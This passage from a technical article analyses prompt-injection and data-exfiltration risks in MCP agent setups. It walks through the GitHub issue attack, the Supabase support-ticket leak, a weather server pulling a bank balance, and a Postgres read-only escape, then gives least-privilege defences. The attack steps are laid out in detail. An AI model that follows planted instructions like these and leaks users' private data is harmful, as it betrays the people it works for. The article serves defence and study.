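| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 26.7% |

A newer model is not always more resistant. The instructions in files never worked on GPT-4.1 but always worked on GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company. The fabricated results never worked on GPT-5.5, so how a model does on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on the other.

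Zero failures in 15 trials doesn't rule out a true failure rate of nearly one in five with much confidence. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^15, which is still about 5% when p is 0.18. An 18% failure rate would be enough for an attacker who can plant text in many documents. The COPEX trials are even weaker evidence than 15 independent trials, because they repeat five scenarios at a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time.

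Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the outcome for 15 of the 25 attack types. When GPT-5.5 rescored those trials, the two judges agreed on 84.2% of them.

Success rates have changed much less for attacks that don't depend on the model's judgement. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with three newer ones on attacks through WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. The two attacks on tool registration succeeded 100% of the time on the older models, and 94% and 100% of the time on the newer ones.

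### What scanners found

A company could scan a server before letting anyone install it. To test such scanning, Zhao and colleagues wrote a generator that combines ready-made harmful and harmless parts into working servers. With ten tools and ten resources to choose from, and at least one of each in every server, it can produce (2^10 − 1)^2 = 1,046,529 different servers. The researchers generated 120, ten for each category, and ran two open-source scanners on them.

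The first, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, flagged only four of the 120, all because of poisoned tool descriptions. It checks little besides tool descriptions and how data moves between tools. It also has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to inspect a server's source code and configuration. Using GPT-4o, it detected all ten servers with harmful resource code and seven of the ten with harmful resource output, but none of those with misleading resource descriptions. When the problem was in a tool instead, it detected seven servers with harmful code, two with harmful output and four with misleading descriptions.

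Code that runs an unexpected command can be spotted in the source, but a misleading description may look ordinary until someone compares it with the data. The scanner's score of seven out of ten for resource output probably overstates its performance, because the generated servers were self-contained packages and the scanner could read the planted text in their source. That text would not be in the source of a server that fetches a document from elsewhere when someone reads the resource.

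All 120 servers were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored perfectly, and the experiment doesn't measure how often either scanner would raise a false alarm.

Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took ten minutes, which Zhao and colleagues call costly and slow. Scanning 16,000 servers once would cost about $8,000, which seems affordable for the operator of a large catalogue. But the operator would have to scan again after every update, and results varied from one run to the next. In Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*, Zhao said he knew of no tool that covered every attack in the taxonomy.

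### Content that changes after approval

Even a perfect scan of a server would not show whether its resources are safe to read, because the content the server returns can contain hidden instructions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, gives this threat a separate entry, "resource content poisoning". The instructions could be in an invisible comment in a shared document, a database text field, a reply from another service or a configuration file.

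Shen and colleagues call tool descriptions static and contrast them with resources, whose content an attacker can keep changing to suit the situation. They overstate the contrast, since another of their entries describes servers that silently replace tool descriptions after installation. But changing a tool's description usually means changing the server, whereas a mailbox or shared document can change while the server stays the same.

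The attacker therefore only needs to contribute text that the server will later return, not control the server itself. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) uses the term "context integrity" for the requirement that the system prevent the model from interpreting an outsider's text as instructions. A non-malicious server that accurately returns whatever is in a database doesn't provide this protection. Even if an audit rules out harmful code in the server, the server could still return harmful text.

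Update notifications make this harder to control. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the notification contains the resource's address and a subscription number, but not the new text or a description of what changed. If the host then rereads the resource and adds the result to the context automatically, unchecked text replaces the approved text. The specification's resource entries have no field for a version number or a hash (a short value computed from the content that changes if the content does). They can include a last-modified date, but the server supplies it.

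A host can compute its own hash of a resource when the user approves it, compare the hash at every later read and show the user any changes. This works for a staff manual that changes twice a year, but it would be impractical for a mailbox or a system log, where almost every read would trigger another approval request.

Shen and colleagues recommend using hashes or signatures, removing hidden comments, filtering suspicious text, allowing only trusted addresses and raising an alert when content changes unexpectedly. These measures help more against hidden instructions than against false data. A signature can show that the bookshop's supplier published a price list, but not that the prices are right, and a filter for commands won't flag a wrong price.

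A host can also scan content every time it arrives. Birhan and colleagues tested a separate model that examined tool descriptions and each tool response before they entered the context. It reduced the average success rate of eight attacks across four models from 80.6% to 53.8%. The eight did not include either attack in the table above, so the result is only a rough guide to how well scanning would work against poisoned documents.

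### Whether choosing resources by hand helps

In many hosts a person has to attach each resource, which makes poisoning harder in some ways. If the model never sees the catalogue, a misleading description can't lead it to choose the wrong entry. And a user who attaches only files they wrote, from a server they trust, keeps most strangers' text out of the context.

But users already had to attach each resource manually in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, because none of the hosts let the model choose resources. Harmful code still succeeded in every trial, because attaching the resource runs the code. Harmful output succeeded in 67.8% of trials overall and in every trial in Claude Desktop.

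Manual selection also relies on the user, rather than the model, to spot misleading descriptions, and people may not be good at this. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) summarises earlier user studies in which many participants had difficulty identifying malicious servers. Those studies were about whole servers, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing single resources.

The more basic problem is that users choose a resource by its name, usually before seeing its contents. People often attach a long document, such as a 60-page contract, to a chat because they don't want to read it. Even someone who skims it could miss a false sentence, and won't see a comment that the viewer hides.

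Zhao and colleagues recommend that hosts display the full content of a resource and remind users to verify it before it goes to the model. Users can do this for half a page of meeting notes, but verifying a 10,000-line log means doing the work they wanted the model to do.

The preview also has to show the text that the model will receive. If the host reads a resource once for the preview and again after the user approves it, a malicious server can return harmless text the first time and different text the second. The host can prevent this by saving the text it displayed and sending that copy to the model.

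## GitHub and a bank account: private data carried out through another channel

Planted text is more dangerous when the session also has private data and an outbound channel. In two demonstrations from mid-2025, researchers moved data from a private store to a place where an outsider could read it. One used a single credential for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The other took a bank balance from one server and sent it out through another.

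### From a public issue to a private salary

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, but only people with permission can see a private one. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with both kinds through the user's account.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner described an attack on this arrangement. Their test account had a public repository with a Pac-Man game and several private repositories with personal information. They opened an issue on the game that asked in visible text for more information about the game's author. Then, acting as the user, they asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the issues.

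The agent read the planted issue, then the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project) in the game's repository. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could read, mentioned a private project and included the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Almost every step used access that GitHub or the user had granted:

| Step | What allowed it |
|---|---|
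| 1. An outsider opens an issue | GitHub accepts issues from anyone on a public repository |
| 2. The agent reads the issue | The user asked for this, and the token can read issues |
| 3. The model follows the text | Nothing reliably separates the issue's text from the user's request |
| 4. The agent reads private repositories | The same token covers them |
| 5. The agent opens a pull request with what it found | The same token can write to the public repository |
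| 6. The outsider reads the pull request | The repository is public |

The attack could reach the private repositories because the server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. It didn't use a bug in the server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison points out that this single server meets all three of his conditions for data theft.

Invariant doesn't say which kind of token it used. An older "classic" token would fit, because its `repo` scope allows reading and writing in every repository the user can access. The server's June 2026 documentation (GitHub, 2026) still lists `repo` as the required scope for most tools, including the one that only fetches a file.

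By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so someone who had asked about a Pac-Man game could have noticed a call to open a private repository and refused it. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would avoid the attack, but that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow".

Invariant describes one successful run and gives no success rate. It claims that the vulnerability affects any agent using GitHub's server, whatever the model. Any agent with such a token does have the access, but one run with one model can't show how often other models would follow the text. Invariant also sells security tools for agents, including the one it recommends for defending against this attack.

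### A weather server that asked for a bank balance

Two months later, *Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) demonstrated the same kind of theft with two servers. One was a simple server for the British online bank Monzo, connected to Croce's own account. The other was a malicious weather server. Both ran on the user's computer and connected to Claude Desktop 0.12.9.

The researchers built the weather server by adding fewer than 25 lines to an example from the official MCP documentation. They added a tool that sends data to webhook.site, a free service that displays whatever is sent to a given web address, and a prompt, which in MCP is a template that the user invokes. In the template, they presented the bank balance as something the model needed for weather advice on a budget, such as whether to take a taxi, and sending the data out as a way to improve the service.

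When Croce invoked the template, the model found and called the bank server's balance tool, then called the weather server's sending tool. His balance of £1,469.36 appeared on the webhook.site page together with his location and the time. The setup took under two hours and cost nothing.

The bank server and the weather server never communicated with each other. The balance travelled like this:

1. Claude Desktop sent the model's request to the bank server.
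2. The bank server returned the balance to Claude Desktop, which put it into the context.
3. The model copied the balance into the arguments of a call to the weather server.
4. Claude Desktop delivered that call, and the weather server posted the data to the web.

The servers stayed isolated from each other throughout, but this didn't protect the balance. The bank server received a properly authorised request and could not determine where its answer would go next.

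This was a single demonstration on one author's account. Croce and South don't name the model version or give a success rate. Claude Desktop required approval before every call, including the last one, and the attacker, acting as the user, approved them all. Croce and South assume that ordinary users would do the same, which is plausible but untested. The attack also requires the victim to have a bank server installed and a current login, which for Monzo expired after about 30 hours.

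This case differs from the GitHub one because the user chose to run the template, so its instructions had some of the user's own authority. A model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved documents might still follow a template that the user selected.

The weather server might not have needed the model, since a local server could probably have found the bank token in the computer's settings files and used it directly. The route through the model matters more when the malicious server runs remotely or in a container.

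### Why a review of each server misses the risk

Suppose a company reviews each server before allowing it. The company marks a server U if it returns text that outsiders can write, P if it reads private data, and O if it can send data out. A server that fetches web pages gets U, a file server gets P, and an email server that only sends gets O. No server has all three marks, so each might pass the review. But a session that uses all three servers has all three marks, and text planted on a web page can make the agent email a private file.

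A careful reviewer might have caught Croce and South's weather server, because a weather service has no obvious need for a bank balance. The same reviewer would find nothing comparable in the three servers above. Each can be non-malicious and free of bugs, and the risk appears only when someone connects them to the same session.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how common each part is. They are a different team from the one that tested malicious servers. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public catalogues. A language model labelled the tools from their descriptions and reviewers checked the labels, which left 5,666 suspected tools. The researchers then ran tools in a real host and confirmed that 1,062 of them, on 370 servers, worked as suspected.

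Of the 1,360 servers, 128 take in outside text, 155 read private data and 96 can send data out. Only two do all three. A review that rejected only servers with a complete route would therefore approve 1,358 of them. Taking one server for each part gives up to 128 × 155 × 96, or about 1.9 million, combinations, although nobody would install most of them. (The paper's subtotals are off by one or two servers, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

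These counts are probably too low, for several reasons:

- About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others failed to run.
- The sample includes only servers that start directly through two common package runners. GitHub's own server comes as a Docker image or a hosted service, so this rule probably excluded it.
- The paper's later experiments use one Gmail server to take in outside text in one test and to send data out in another. A mailbox is also private, so that server alone seems to have all three parts.
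- The paper counts a web-fetching tool as a way in for outside text but usually not as a way out, although the requested address can carry data.

### How often a complete chain works

Zhao, Hou and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools. In each trial, a user asked the code editor Cursor to fetch something containing planted text, such as a web page. The researchers counted a success only when private data reached the intended recipient.

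Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The most successful chain joined a web-fetching server, the file server and Gmail, and worked in eight of its ten trials. Three tools on a single Microsoft 365 server leaked old emails in three of ten trials.

The only chain that failed every time linked a web scraper, a project planner and a tool that creates folders in a record collection. The researchers think these functions had too little in common for the model to combine them naturally. If so, servers that people connect for the same kind of work are the most likely to form a working chain.

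In these tests, Cursor ran every tool call without user approval. Confirmation dialogs would have stopped some of the leaks, but many people turn them off. The paper cites Anthropic's usage figures, in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically.

### Limiting the token, the session or the set of servers

The most direct fix for the GitHub case is at step 4, with a token that can't read the private repositories. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens in October 2022, more than two years before Invariant's demonstration. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, each token covers a single user's or organisation's repositories, and its creator can limit it to specific repositories.

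With a token for the Pac-Man repository alone, the agent would still have read the planted issue and might still have followed its instructions, but GitHub would have refused its request for a private repository. GitHub makes that check itself, so the planted text can't bypass it. In the discussion thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, a commenter called losvedir likewise recommended assuming that an agent may do anything its credential allows and limiting the token to one repository.

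Limiting a fine-grained GitHub token to one private repository doesn't keep hostile text out, because every such token can also read public repositories. An agent with that token could still read a stranger's issue on a public project. The token wouldn't let the agent post private data to a public repository, but the agent might be able to send the data out through another server in the session.

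Fine-grained tokens also have practical drawbacks. They still don't support every feature of classic tokens, and someone who works on ten projects may need ten tokens. Developers often need access to two repositories at once, for example to fix a library and then update the application that uses it.

Invariant recommends limiting each session to one repository. Software between the host and the server can enforce this without changing the token by checking each tool call. If one call names the Pac-Man repository and a later call names another, the software blocks the later call. The user can work on any repository without creating a new token, as long as each session uses only one.

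This rule is more convenient but harder to implement correctly. Invariant's example compares the repository and owner named in each call. GitHub's code-search tool takes only a search query, which can cover several repositories, so the rule would need to handle searches separately. If the software that applies the rule fails or the user bypasses it, the token still gives access to everything it covers.

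Both repairs also leave data inside a single repository exposed. A public repository can have security alerts that only its maintainers can see, and GitHub's server has optional tools for reading them. If the token allows this, planted text could lead the agent to copy an alert into a public comment without accessing a second repository.

Limiting access to GitHub repositories does not protect the bank balance, because the balance came from a different service. Croce and South advise users never to approve data passing between servers without a clear need, and to remove servers they don't use. The simplest way to apply this is to use the bank server in its own session. In a conversation with only the weather server, there would be no balance tool for the template to use, so the model would have no balance to send.

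Separate sessions also help with servers nobody suspects, since the user doesn't have to judge which one is malicious. They help less when a single server has all three parts. For GitHub's server, the user would need separate sessions for public and private work, each with its own token. The separation fails if the user pastes data from one session into the other, or if the host carries memories between them.

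Croce and South propose that hosts do some of this automatically. Users could mark a server as sensitive, which would restrict how it works with other servers, and each server would declare at installation which others it needs. A weather server that declared a need for bank data would look odd. However, these rules would hinder useful combinations of servers, and users might approve the declarations as readily as they approve tool calls.

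### What GitHub has changed

Invariant wrote that GitHub alone couldn't fix the problem by patching the server. GitHub has since added several protections. Most of them make the attack harder but don't limit which repositories the agent can read.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began blocking tool calls that would expose passwords, keys and other secrets in public repositories. The check is on by default there, though a user can bypass a block. It wouldn't have stopped Invariant's attack, because a salary and a moving plan aren't credentials. GitHub acknowledges that the check won't stop leaks of other data and recommends least-privileged tokens.

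In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added two protections against planted text. The server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and some hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. This wouldn't have helped in the Pac-Man case either, since the planted request was visible.

The other protection, lockdown mode, would have been more effective, but users have to turn it on. In public repositories, it hides issues and comments written by anyone without push access (permission to change the project's files). An agent that tried to open the planted issue would get an error.

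GitHub's documented list of functions covered by lockdown mode includes those that return a pull request's description, comments and reviews, but not those that return its changed files or commits. An outsider who opens a pull request also writes its changed files and commits, and could put instructions in a code comment.

Lockdown mode also blocks some of the work people want agents to do. A maintainer who asks an agent to go through bug reports wants it to read reports from strangers. GitHub's guidance for automated workflows lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the tasks for which users can safely turn lockdown mode off, if the workflow has suitable safety controls.

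The filter has also had a bug that appeared when several people shared one server over HTTP: it checked authors using the first user's credentials, even for other users' requests. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected and rates the severity at 6.0. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a wrong result could let untrusted text through to the model. A repository limit on each user's token would still have held, because GitHub checks it separately.

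In January 2026, GitHub (2026) made the server hide tools that a classic token has no permission to use. This falls short of least privilege because it filters tools and not repositories. With a `repo`-scoped token, the file-reading tool stays available and works on every private repository the user can reach.

The server's read-only mode acts at step 5 by removing the tools for opening pull requests and writing comments. The agent can still read private data but can't publish it through GitHub. This mode suits someone who only wants explanations of code, provided that no other server in the session can send data out.

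GitHub's documentation for the server now advises users to grant only the permissions they need and to use different tokens for different projects. That is the right advice for this attack, but users have to follow it themselves.

The same weakness has appeared in a newer product, GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically, for example when somebody opens an issue. *GitLost*, Levi's 2026 report for Noma Security, describes how an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one.

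The `allowed-repos` setting in these workflows limits which repositories the agent can reach. If the user filters content by who wrote it but leaves out `allowed-repos`, GitHub treats the setting as "all". GitHub's *Example* for repository maintenance sets it to `myorg/*`, which covers every repository in the organisation. Levi's case calls for separating a public repository from the private ones beside it, and this value wouldn't do that. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives a better example, which names a single repository. It also notes that the workflow's token sets the outer limit on access and filtering can only narrow it.

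### Whether the models are at fault

A model that treated the Pac-Man issue only as a bug report would have leaked nothing, even with the same token. It's reasonable to blame the models and leave the protocol unchanged, because the server carried out valid requests and the leak happened when the model treated a stranger's text as the user's wishes. Companies also give employees access to both customer records and email, and rely mostly on their judgement.

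Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Zhao, Hou and colleagues, who ran the chain of web page, file and Gmail with different models. They used up to five hosts and three wordings of the planted text, with five trials of each combination. Adding up their results gives:

| Model | Leaks | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 11 | 75 |
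| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |

Two models never leaked the file, although the protocol was the same in every trial. The host also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1, which leaked the file in nine of 15 trials in OpenAI's Codex but only three of 60 in other hosts.

The researchers conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the model's reasoning and safety training, which tools are available, and how those tools work together. But they also write that the root cause isn't an intrinsic flaw in the models, and they blame MCP for failing to isolate untrusted text and enforce least privilege. These claims are easier to reconcile if we separate how often an attack works from how much data it can take.

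Suppose planted text succeeds with probability p, and a successful attack discloses data worth L. The expected loss from each attempt is then p × L. A better model lowers p, and a narrower token or a smaller set of servers lowers L. If the session can't read any private data, there is nothing to disclose even when p is 1.

A user can work out an upper limit on L before starting by listing what the session can read, but p is much harder to know. The 75 trials used only three wordings, and a determined attacker would try others. Invariant's attack succeeded against Opus 4, which was then Anthropic's newest and strongest model. In a different test by Birhan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 followed instructions in files every time, although the older GPT-5 resisted every attempt in these trials.

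Better models still matter, because permissions can't protect data that the task itself requires. A user who needs private files and email in one conversation has to rely partly on the model. The Supabase demonstration, in which planted text arrived in a support ticket, raises the same problem for databases.

The protocol deserves more blame in the bank case than in the GitHub case. Croce and South criticize MCP for only recommending approval dialogs and for giving users no immediate way to set boundaries between servers. This criticism is fair in the bank case, where the user could only approve calls one at a time or disconnect a server. The GitHub user could have set a boundary with the fine-grained token, without any change to MCP.

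## Postgres and Supabase: what read-only database access does and does not limit

A narrower token would have kept the agent out of private GitHub repositories. The equivalent limit for a database is the permissions on the account that an MCP server logs in with. Anthropic's original MCP server for PostgreSQL (or Postgres), a widely used open-source database, relied instead on its own code, which was only meant to stop the agent from changing data.

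Anthropic released the server in November 2024 as a reference implementation. According to its README, *PostgreSQL*, it offered a resource for each table that listed the column names and data types. Its `query` tool ran any SQL statement inside a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and Postgres blocks changes to data inside a read-only one.

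### How callers could escape the read-only limit

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw that let a caller leave the read-only transaction and then change or delete data. For each query, the server did the following:

1. It took a connection to the database from a shared pool.
2. It told Postgres to begin a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the caller's SQL unchanged.
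4. It cancelled the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

The software library the server used accepted several statements in one string, so in step 3 a caller could send a statement that ended the transaction and then one that changed data. The read-only transaction was already over by the second statement, so Postgres ran it normally and step 4 could not undo it. In a test, Datadog Security Labs deleted every table in a database this way. The caller could be an agent following a malicious request from a chatbot user.

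A security researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog's team found it independently and reported it, with a patch, in April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, fixed its own version of the server within days. Anthropic corrected the source code and archived the server on 29 May, but by August it hadn't published a corrected package, and people were still downloading the vulnerable one about 21,000 times a week. The Model Context Protocol project now keeps its archived servers for historical reference only.

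### Why the limit belongs in the database account

The server ran its own commands and the caller's SQL on the same connection and under the same account, so the caller could end the transaction the server had set up. Postgres checks an account's permissions for every statement, and an ordinary account can't give itself more. If the server had logged in with an account that could only read, a caller who ended the transaction would have gained little, because Postgres would still have refused any writes.

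Datadog Security Labs recommends a restricted account in any case, but found that a caller with one could still change the settings of a shared connection. For example, setting a time limit of one millisecond would make other users' queries on that connection fail. The patch sends the SQL in a form that allows only one statement, and closes the connection after each call.

Other wrappers block SQL that contains anything on a list of forbidden inputs. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the list in Amazon's Postgres server was incomplete, so SQL planted in content could change data despite the read-only limit. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described another flaw in the same check that could let an attacker run commands on the machine hosting the database.

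AWS says the strongest control is a dedicated account with only the necessary privileges, because the database enforces those limits regardless of the SQL it receives. AWS also suggests forcing read-only transactions for that account. In Postgres, a session can change that default setting, so the account must still have no write permission.

Repairing a wrapper doesn't reduce what an agent can read. The reference server's flaw let callers write, but the server had always let them read every table its account could read. A dedicated account reduces that access only if the administrator also limits what the account can read. AWS advises granting read access only to the parts of the database the agent needs.

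### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase hosts Postgres databases for application developers and provides an MCP server for working with them. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make an agent disclose private records through this server. Willison (2025) quotes their account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

In the scenario, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. An attacker posing as a customer has written one of them, instructing the agent to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker reads the tokens in the ticket. As with GitHub's server, a single server supplies the private data, the attacker's text and the outbound channel.

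Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, from a vendor of access-control software, sets out the three parties' permissions:

| Person or program | Database role | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Can create their own ticket and messages |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Can read and answer tickets, but not sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Can run any SQL on any table |

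In Postgres, a role is an account or a group of accounts. The fictional company in the scenario had applied least privilege to its customers and support staff, so the support worker could have followed the ticket's instructions exactly without leaking the tokens. But a developer then opened the ticket with an agent that had access to everything.

### Row-level security and the administrative key

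By default, a Postgres account with permission to read a table can read all of its rows. If a ticket system keeps every customer's tickets in one table, that account can read them all. Row-level security (RLS) lets the table's owner restrict access by adding policies, each with a condition that Postgres tests for every row. If the condition is that the ticket belongs to the logged-in customer, each customer sees only their own tickets.

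Postgres therefore makes two checks. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that grants determine whether a role can perform an operation on a table, and policies determine which rows the operation applies to. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a table with row-level security enabled but no policies returns no rows.

Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always skip row-level security policies, and a table's owner normally does too. Supabase's `service_role` is exempt for work such as a nightly billing job that has to process every customer. The agent in the demonstration was using this role, so Postgres wouldn't have applied any policy on `integration_tokens` to it.

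Supabase disputed part of the criticism in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which argues that MCP doesn't bypass RLS, which remains "fully enforced", but adds that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. This is technically correct, because Postgres's own rules exempt that role from RLS, but it makes no practical difference to the owner of the tokens.

### What Supabase advises

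Supabase also wrote that there had been no reported case of a customer's data leaking through MCP. The demonstration was staged, and Willison's account gives no success rate. Still, the company accepted the main point, and its main recommendation was never to connect agents directly to production data, meaning the live data of a running application. It had added a warning to query results telling the model not to follow commands in them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content, but these measures only reduced the risk.

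Supabase's current documentation gives the same advice. Developers should use a development project with invented or obfuscated data, review every tool call, and not give the server to their customers, because it acts with the developer's permissions. Those who must connect real data should turn on read-only mode, which runs all SQL as a read-only Postgres user. According to the server's README, this mode also disables the other tools that make changes.

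Invented data is the best protection available here, but many people won't use it. The 2025 post acknowledges that people who build applications alone with AI tools often lack separate environments and work directly on the production database. A developer tracing one customer's problem may also need that customer's real records.

For those users, the guidance recommends read-only mode as a fallback and mentions no tables or rows that the read-only user can't see. In 2025, Supabase listed access tokens with data-level permissions among its planned improvements. The documentation still tells developers who register their own application for the server to grant that application write access to every available scope, because the server doesn't yet support finer-grained scopes.

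### Changing, reading and sending data

Read-only access stops an agent from changing data in a database, but it doesn't limit which data the agent can read or where the agent can send it. The database connection needs a separate limit for each of these.

PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes `pg_read_all_data`, a built-in role that lets an agent read every table and view but not write to them. Row-level security (RLS) policies still apply unless an administrator adds an exemption. An agent with this role couldn't change salaries, but it could read the whole payroll table if that table had no RLS policies.

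Read-only access can also expose data outside the database's tables. An account with the necessary privilege can use SQL to read files on the database's machine, so Forkast, reporting on a flaw in a server called Postgres MCP Pro, recommends a role without that privilege. Supabase's read-only mode still allows the use of a tool that retrieves logs, including those of the login service.

Supabase can also limit its server to one project, and without this setting the server can reach all of a user's projects. The limit wouldn't have helped in the demonstration, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

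Read-only mode doesn't limit reading, but it would have helped here because the tokens reached the attacker through a new row in the support messages table, which a read-only account can't add. Willison makes this point in Supabase's defence, but warns that the risk remains enormous even in read-only mode.

In read-only mode, the agent might still have read the tokens and could then have sent them out through another server in the session. A support worker could also email the tokens to the attacker by asking the agent to draft a reply to the ticket and sending it without reading it closely.

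### From two million values to 600

To limit what the agent can read, an administrator has to choose which rows and columns it can access. Suppose the bookshop has a table of 50,000 orders with 40 columns, including customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and notes. The owner wants an agent to answer questions about the 200 unfulfilled orders. The agent needs only the order number, status and due date for each.

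An account that can read the whole table exposes

50,000 × 40 = 2,000,000 values.

An account limited to those rows and columns exposes

200 × 3 = 600 values,

or 0.03% of the table. The following SQL sets up such an account. It assumes that the table's owner runs it and has the right to create roles.

```sql
-- An account for the agent's server
CREATE ROLE order_agent LOGIN;

-- Permission to read three columns
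GRANT SELECT (order_no, status, due_on)
  ON orders TO order_agent;

-- Permission to see only unfinished orders
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY agent_unfinished ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO order_agent
  USING (status IN ('waiting', 'delayed'));

-- A view that contains just those columns
CREATE VIEW unfinished_orders
  WITH (security_invoker = true) AS
  SELECT order_no, status, due_on FROM orders;

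GRANT SELECT ON unfinished_orders TO order_agent;
```

The administrator also needs to give the account a password or another way to log in. A view is a saved query that other queries can treat as a table. Here it gives the model a small, clearly named table, while the column grant and the policy enforce the limits. If the agent queries `orders` directly, it gets the same three columns of the same 200 rows, and Postgres rejects any query that includes another column. The account has no permission to write to `orders`, so its access to that table is read-only.

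Applying only one of the two limits leaves much more exposed:

| Access to the orders table | Rows | Columns | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 50,000 | 40 | 2,000,000 |
| Column limit only | 50,000 | 3 | 150,000 |
| Row limit only | 200 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Both limits | 200 | 3 | 600 |

The `security_invoker` line is easy to leave out. Without it, Postgres applies the permissions and row policies of the view's owner, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains. In this example, the view's owner also owns the table and is normally exempt from its policies. The agent could then read all 50,000 rows (150,000 values) through the view, even though the policy was correct.

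On Supabase, the same omission could make those values public. In existing projects, Supabase automatically grants all privileges on new tables in the `public` schema to the role for signed-out visitors, and in Postgres these default grants also cover views.

Switching on RLS also affects the other accounts that use the table. The shop website's queries will return no orders until it has its own policy, unless it logs in as the owner or another exempt role. If the table already has an ordinary policy that covers all users, Postgres combines it with the new one using OR, so the agent can read any row that either policy allows. The simplest check is to log in as `order_agent`, count the rows, and try to read a customer's phone number.

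The number of values is only a rough measure of risk. A phone number is more sensitive than a due date, and a single access token can be worth more to a thief than the rest of the database. The 600 values also cover only one point in time. New orders keep arriving, so an agent that queries the view every day for a year will see far more than 200 orders.

The narrow view also leaves out the notes column, which may contain text that customers typed, including text meant for an agent. If the shop's own software sets the order number, the status and the date, an outsider can't use this view to put a sentence in front of the model. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent had to read customers' messages to do its job, so the developer couldn't leave those out, but could have withheld the tokens table without losing anything.

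### What table schemas reveal

The reference server's resources contained only the names and types of each table's columns, not its rows. This description of a table's structure is called a schema, though Postgres also uses that word for a named group of tables, such as `public`. The schema of the orders table would show that the shop stores phone numbers, but it would not include the numbers themselves.

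Table and column names can themselves be sensitive. A table called `disciplinary_cases` or a column called `hiv_status` shows what an organisation records about people, and a table named after a company can reveal a planned takeover. Schemas also help an attacker. The planted ticket in the Supabase demonstration included the name of the table to read, which a real outsider would have to know or guess. If the agent has the list of tables, the attacker could make a vaguer request and the agent could find a promising table itself.

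Restricting the account shortens this list but doesn't fully hide the database's structure. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, describes a server of the same design that builds its schema resources from `information_schema.columns`, a standard view that shows an account only the columns it has some permission on. The resource for the orders table would therefore list three columns instead of 40. But Postgres also keeps table and column names in system catalogues, which every account can normally read. An agent with a general query tool can find the names of the other 37 columns there, though not their contents.

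For some work, an agent needs only the database schema. A developer can give a model the schema, ask it to write a query, and run the query themselves, so the rows never enter the model's context unless the developer pastes them in. Supabase's server allows roughly this. It has a tool that describes the database's structure as TypeScript types, in a different feature group from the tool that runs SQL, so a developer can enable the first group and leave the second off.

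### Questions that a narrow view can't answer

The bookshop's owner may next ask which supplier causes the most delays. The agent can't answer because the view has no supplier column. Yet much of the appeal of connecting an agent to a database is that people can ask questions nobody planned for. Datadog Security Labs notes this conflict, explaining that a traditional application would let users control only small parts of a fixed query, whereas agents often need more open-ended tools.

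The administrator could grant the supplier column, which adds 200 values, or create a view that counts delayed orders for each supplier. With 30 suppliers, the view would expose only 60 values and no individual orders. The agent's account can't read suppliers' names, so the view would have to run with its owner's permissions, which means leaving out `security_invoker`. Each view takes a few minutes to write, but the shop owner has to wait for it, and a small shop may not have anyone who can write one. Such a shop might reasonably accept wider read access for an agent that has no outbound channel and doesn't read customers' text.

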